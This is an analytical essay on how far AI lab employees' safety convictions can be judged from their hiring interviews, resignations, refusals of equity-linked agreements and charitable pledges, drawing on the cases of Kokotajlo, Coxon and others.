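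Kidd thinks that leaders and people who work with little supervision benefit greatly from what he calls "deep mission alignment", because nobody checks what they do each day. He doesn't think it is necessary for many jobs in finance, law, personnel or marketing, though MATS still hires only about 2% of applicants for its operations jobs. In his first month in the field, someone told him that newcomers have to work out "what tier of god-tier" they are. He took this to mean that his background in physics and three years leading an effective altruism group might not be enough.

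A mentor who has worked with someone for three months can see things that are hard to fake, such as whether she drops a fashionable project when it turns out to be useless for safety. That makes a good reference better evidence of commitment than anything an applicant writes about herself. But mentors may think more highly of people who share their opinions. Someone who came to worry about AI on her own in another country, and has never worked with anyone in Berkeley or London, could be sincere but have nobody to vouch for her.

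### Anthropic's question about its shares

Anthropic asks candidates directly about their commitment to safety. According to Axios, every applicant has a culture interview with an employee. One candidate remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions but don't have to follow a script.

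The question seems to be fairly new. Two former employees said it was not part of the process before, and posts on Blind, a website where people discuss their employers anonymously, suggest that candidates were being asked it in 2025. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the company has had a culture interview since its first day. A source told Axios that her brother Dario, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. His worry makes sense, because recruits in 2025 could already see that the shares might make them rich.

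Candidates who would gladly give up their shares to prevent a catastrophe can easily say so in an interview, but so can candidates who want the money and have guessed what the interviewer hopes to hear. Neither group has the money yet, so it is easy for them to say they wouldn't mind losing it.

The question also gets easier to prepare for as more people hear about it, and some candidates pay for coaching. Aline Lerner, who founded an interview coaching company, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises your salary by $200,000. The table uses invented pass rates to show what might happen to the interview's value if half of all candidates were sincere.

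| What candidates know | Sincere candidates who pass | Pretenders who pass | Share of those who pass who are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question surprises them | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| They have read about it | 85% | 65% | 57% |
| They have rehearsed an answer | 90% | 80% | 53% |

In the last row, the interview has hardly changed the mix of people whom Anthropic hires.

Asking candidates how they would feel if their shares went to zero might even turn away some of the right people. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly told the interviewer they would not be happy, because they wanted to do good while building a business that could last. They thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Most sincere people would be upset to lose their savings, and an employee could be miserable about the money and still support the decision that caused the loss. If interviewers want candidates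 to sound cheerful about it, they will tend to choose people who are unusually selfless or good at pretending.

The interview may also discourage a few people who care mainly about money from applying, though the amount they could make at Anthropic would tempt most of them to try. The company also refuses to negotiate over pay, which may put off candidates who want to bargain. Employees who said in an interview that safety should come before the share price may find it harder to object later if the company acts on that principle.

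Anthropic also asks candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and what they did about it. This is probably a better question, because past decisions are harder to invent than feelings about a hypothetical future, and a former colleague can sometimes confirm the story. Candidates can still rehearse their answers, and a 22-year-old may have had few chances to give up anything important.

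### Moving between employers

Someone who leaves a company may still be working on the same problem. Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and now helps to lead alignment science at Anthropic. His move adds to OpenAI's staff turnover, even though a survey of people who stay in AI safety would include him. High turnover at a lab is therefore poor evidence that its researchers have stopped caring about safety, and they may have left because they cared about it more than their managers did.

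Low turnover is just as hard to interpret. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, observed that Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever started after OpenAI, had lost one prominent member but that the rest of its team had turned down lucrative offers. They may have stayed because they believed in its plan to build superintelligence safely, because they expected their shares to be worth more than the offers, or both. Kidd similarly suggested that Sutskever might make more money from his own company than he would have by staying at OpenAI.

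The labs don't seem to publish turnover figures for their safety teams. The most useful record would show how many of the people a lab hired for safety work in a given year were still doing such work three years later, at that lab or anywhere else. It should separately count people who moved to capabilities work at the same company, since they would keep their colleagues and unvested shares, and few outsiders would notice they had left the field.

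## What they do when conviction and money conflict

A few people at AI companies have had to choose publicly between money and what their beliefs seemed to require. Their choices are better evidence of motive than most career moves.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance. He resigned in April 2024, having gradually lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the share-based pay they had already earned.

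Kokotajlo refused. He wrote online that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, and explained when a reader asked that for every $85 he gave up, the family kept about $15. TIME magazine later put the equity at approximately $2 million. The two figures are compatible:

family's wealth with the equity = $2 million ÷ 0.85 ≈ $2.35 million

family's wealth without it = $2.35 million − $2 million ≈ $350,000

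Both figures are rough. The equity consisted of units that staff could sell only at events OpenAI hosted, and Kokotajlo wasn't sure how to value it.

Kokotajlo probably kept his equity in the end. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity and never would, even from people who, like Kokotajlo, hadn't signed. Quartz reported that the company also promised to drop the ban on criticism and release former employees from it, unless the ban bound both sides. Kokotajlo later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his refusal "ended up working out better than I expected", and contrasted his case with that of a colleague who, he believed, really had lost his equity.

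His expectations when he refused matter more for judging his motives. Friends had pointed out that he could sign and criticise OpenAI anyway, because it would never dare to sue. He and his wife talked it over for some time and took legal advice. He expected a small news story and some approval from people in AI safety, and he was afraid of breaking the law by accident. Even if he had put the chance of OpenAI backing down at 50%, his expected loss would still have been $1 million, nearly three times the value of everything else the family owned.

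Kokotajlo told Patel that the money wouldn't have much changed how his family lived, since two years at OpenAI had left them with plenty. He also expected superintelligent AI to transform the world by about 2030, and asked himself what he would rather have when that was over. This is good evidence that he believed his forecast, because someone only pretending to expect such a transformation would have wanted the $2 million for an ordinary retirement.

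Kokotajlo's refusal is weaker evidence that he feared AI, because people in any industry can object to being silenced by their employer. He had no particular criticism ready at the time and only wanted to be free to make one later.

The people who signed may have been just as worried about AI. Kokotajlo said several of his friends had signed on their last day without reading the whole document, which at the top mentioned losing equity and a couple of pages later mentioned the ban on criticism. Others may have planned to sign and speak out anyway. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Business Insider reported that OpenAI resisted when at least two people asked for more time, and told one that not signing "could impact your equity".

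Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner. OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's equity, but the threat alone could keep people quiet, so the silence of former staff before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were content with the company.

The colleague who Kokotajlo thought had lost his equity was Leopold Aschenbrenner. By Kokotajlo's account, Aschenbrenner had been at OpenAI for less than a year and had no vested equity to lose, but the company offered to let some of it vest if he signed, and he refused. If that is right, he gave up equity, which Kokotajlo had only expected to do. He still went on to start an investment fund that bets on AI.

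### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so his job was to make models more powerful, not to work on safety. His case is therefore better evidence of whether people who build AI believe the warnings about it than of why others become safety researchers.

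Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. If he had stayed until early November, he would have received his first shares less than two weeks before the company went public. He must have known that a sale was coming, because both Anthropic and OpenAI were openly preparing for one, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

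Nobody has published the size of Coxon's grant. If it was $4 million, vesting evenly over four years, he gave up all of it by leaving in September, but could have kept $500,000 by leaving in November. Someone who wanted both fame and money could have waited the two months and then posted the same warning. However, leaving early did make Coxon more credible. He could say he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and Axios made his lost shares the subject of a news story.

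He still had equity in OpenAI, where stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*), so he could profit if talk of danger sells AI. But he accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives and wanted governments to slow it down, which would be an unlikely way to raise the value of his equity. The equity is more relevant as savings, which make it easier to afford to resign.

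Coxon wrote that the fear of extinction among people building AI was "not a marketing stunt". The denial alone is weak evidence, because someone marketing AI would also make it. His resignation is better evidence, because he had left the company whose products such a stunt would have promoted.

Sceptics who suspect marketing have more reason to suspect the people who stayed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post from that week, reports that colleagues called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" and that Dario Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan to keep building. By agreeing, he could look honest without giving anything up, and he made it safer for his staff to agree. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence is harder to explain as advertising, since it is unlikely to attract customers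 or investors.

Coxon had long worried about AI, or had at least known the argument for worrying. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). Will DePue, a former colleague, described him as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did. If DePue was right, Coxon differed from his peers mainly in what he was prepared to do about those risks, though he had acted as they did for three years.

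His complaint in September was fairly mild about Anthropic. The Next Web noted that he had called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he expected it might. On 9 November, about when his first shares would have vested, he told an audience of around 200 at Stanford that frontier labs "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees won't leave en masse.

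His opinion of the labs' leaders seems to have hardened after he left, as we would expect if people's views shift towards those of the people around them. It might also have hardened because he could now speak freely, or because of something the labs did in those two months.

At the same event, Coxon called for a rule that no more than 5% of AI computing power should go to training, according to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026). Asked for career advice, he said that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at frontier labs before AI took over its own development. This advice is odd because he had resigned because he believed those labs were endangering everyone. He may have been thinking of alignment, which he called the most pressing science.

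### Other safety resignations

The largest known wave of departures came from OpenAI in 2024. In August of that year, Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working there on the long-term safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names ten people who had left, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran the superalignment team, and John Schulman, a company co-founder.

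Kokotajlo was a critic, and he made his count from outside, four months after he had left. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" and could not say why each person had gone. Some would have left in an ordinary year. Still, losing 14 of 30 people within months is far more than normal turnover, and Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

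These resignations are good evidence that safety staff were unhappy with OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they would give up money for their beliefs. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, whose shares later made many early employees rich. Neither could have known that in 2024, but both could expect good pay there, which made the move much less risky than Kokotajlo's refusal.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Both published warnings. According to Axios, earlier researchers who quit over safety, particularly at Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares by then. Anyone who leaves a lab gives up the shares they would have earned later, but most of these researchers probably kept much more than Coxon did.

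In December 2025 OpenAI told staff that it was ending the six-month wait before equity vests, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). A researcher who quits after four months can now keep some equity and so sacrifices less money, which would make resigning weaker evidence of conviction than it was in Coxon's case.

### Why most people stay

Far more people stay than resign. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in February 2026, and Anthropic had 5,300 when it went public in November. Even if 100 people had left the two companies in protest, about 99% would have stayed. Most of those employees do not work on safety, and nobody has published a comparable figure for those who do.

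A safety researcher who stays may believe she can do more good with access to the best models and some influence over how her employer uses them. She may be waiting for her shares, or she may have come to see the company as most of her friends there do. Kokotajlo suspected that this last reason applied to the colleagues he left behind. He told Goldman that incentives and majority opinion shape which views seem reasonable inside a company, so it was no surprise that each lab concluded humanity would be better off if that lab won the race.

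A person can have more than one of these reasons. Holden Karnofsky told Wiblin that one reason he joined Anthropic was that AI safety now had plenty of useful, well-defined projects. He listed 39 he wanted to see. He also had a large financial stake in the company through his wife, so he could not have passed for an independent critic wherever he worked. Joining made sense whether he cared most about the projects, the money or his family.

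People who stay may also be close to leaving, so an employment record doesn't show whether someone is content. Kokotajlo had begun to think about quitting OpenAI before its board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, but he didn't resign until the following April, and he regrets waiting.

A better test will come in 2027, when most of Anthropic's staff can sell their shares. If money has been keeping worried people at the company, many of them should leave soon afterwards, though anyone with unvested shares would have a reason to wait. If safety researchers then moved to nonprofits, that would be especially strong evidence that money had kept them there. A researcher who stays after she has more money than she could ever spend is probably not there for the salary, although she might still enjoy the status.

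### Promises to give the money away

According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the offer price. That would leave them with about $28 billion, or $4 billion each. Transformer had put the same pledge at $37.8 billion eight months earlier, in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion.

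A billionaire who pledges 80% of their wealth would give up a great deal of power but hardly any comfort. Someone who gives away 80% of $500,000 makes a much bigger sacrifice. David Callahan, who edits the website Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that he expected the founders to follow through eventually, since there was little else to do with so much money.

The founders could also change their minds. Amodei and some of his colleagues have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public but not legally binding promise to donate at least 10% of their income. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, nevertheless trusts Anthropic's staff to keep most of their promises.

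An employee's promise to donate shares becomes binding when she transfers them, which she can do through a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity controls. She can't take the shares back, but she can decide later which causes should receive the money. Anthropic adds shares of its own when employees give equity away, so each gift does more good at no extra cost to the giver. Employees don't profit from the match, so a matched gift is still decent evidence of generosity. American donors also save tax by giving shares, so they give up less than the shares' market value.

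| Commitment | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the offer price | Promise |
| Giving What We Can pledge | At least 10% of income | Promise, not legally binding |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | Planned by the company |
| Employees' shares in donor-advised funds | Unknown | Irreversible once given |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's stake in Anthropic | Unknown | Already moved to a nonprofit |
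| Anthropic employees' gifts to four political campaigns | $401,250 by March 2026 | Paid |

Moskovitz and Tuna fund AI safety research rather than doing it. A spokesperson said they transferred their stake in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Anthropic's founders could do the same with the 80%.

Most employees have had little opportunity to donate. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth of shares, and staff could sell a few more when the company went public. AsiaOne reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. An employee who has donated nothing by December 2026 may therefore still intend to keep her promise to donate.

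Transformer reported in March that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell their shares, apparently because many thought the company was worth more than $380 billion. They were right, and the shares they kept are now worth about four times as much, whether they held them to give more away later or to get richer.

Even a completed gift may reveal little about whether someone fears AI. An employee who pays for malaria nets cares about strangers, as she would have to for the risk of extinction to influence her choice of career, but she could still think AI is harmless. A gift to AI safety is more direct evidence. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 in 2025, more than that year's income, mostly to politicians who support AI safety laws. Political donations are not tax-deductible in the United States, so the researcher bore their full cost. If the report is accurate,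 it is among the best evidence of conviction in this debate, but it concerns only one person.

Generosity doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Someone who plans to give away most of her shares has an unselfish reason to want their price to rise. If a pause in AI development would halve it, she might oppose the pause for the sake of the charities, and feel more confident in her judgement because she wouldn't be keeping the money.

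### What dissenters gain

People who speak out against a lab may gain attention, a new job and the admiration of their peers, as Kokotajlo did. TIME profiled him, and he now runs the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts the labs' leaders read. Other people in AI safety proposed reimbursing him for the lost equity. One argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major lab should probably not lead an AI safety organisation, and that Kokotajlo had a good chance of leading one. For a person who wanted that kind of career, refusing to sign was partly a way to advance it.

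Giving up the money to gain a reputation would have been a poor trade on the information he had. He was giving up most of his family's wealth, expected little publicity and was frightened of the publicity he might get. He foresaw praise from a few hundred people in his field, which could hardly have been worth $2 million to him unless he cared a great deal about their opinion. His case remains strong evidence of conviction, though his friends' approval may have helped him act on it.

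Coxon had more reason to expect an audience, because earlier resignations had made the news. His posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to paddo. Leike's therefore had about 6 million, so Coxon could have hoped for millions but not counted on anything near 169 million. He also left the industry, which limits what he can earn from his fame. Two months later he said he still felt he was "shouting into the wind". The hope of attention weakens his case somewhat, but it doesn't explain why he left before his shares vested.

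The next researcher to resign will know what happened to Coxon. Someone who has little unvested equity and likes publicity could now see a dramatic resignation as a good career move, so outsiders should ask for more detail about what a resigning researcher gave up.

Researchers who dissent while still employed gain less fame and face more danger than those who have left. In 2024 Kokotajlo joined current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in a letter asking for a "right to warn" the public without retaliation. He told Patel that fear of being sued had weighed heavily on him, and that some people would speak up if the law allowed them to tell the government about a dangerous project. Such a law would make speaking up weaker evidence of courage, but more people would do it, including those who can't afford to lose $2 million.
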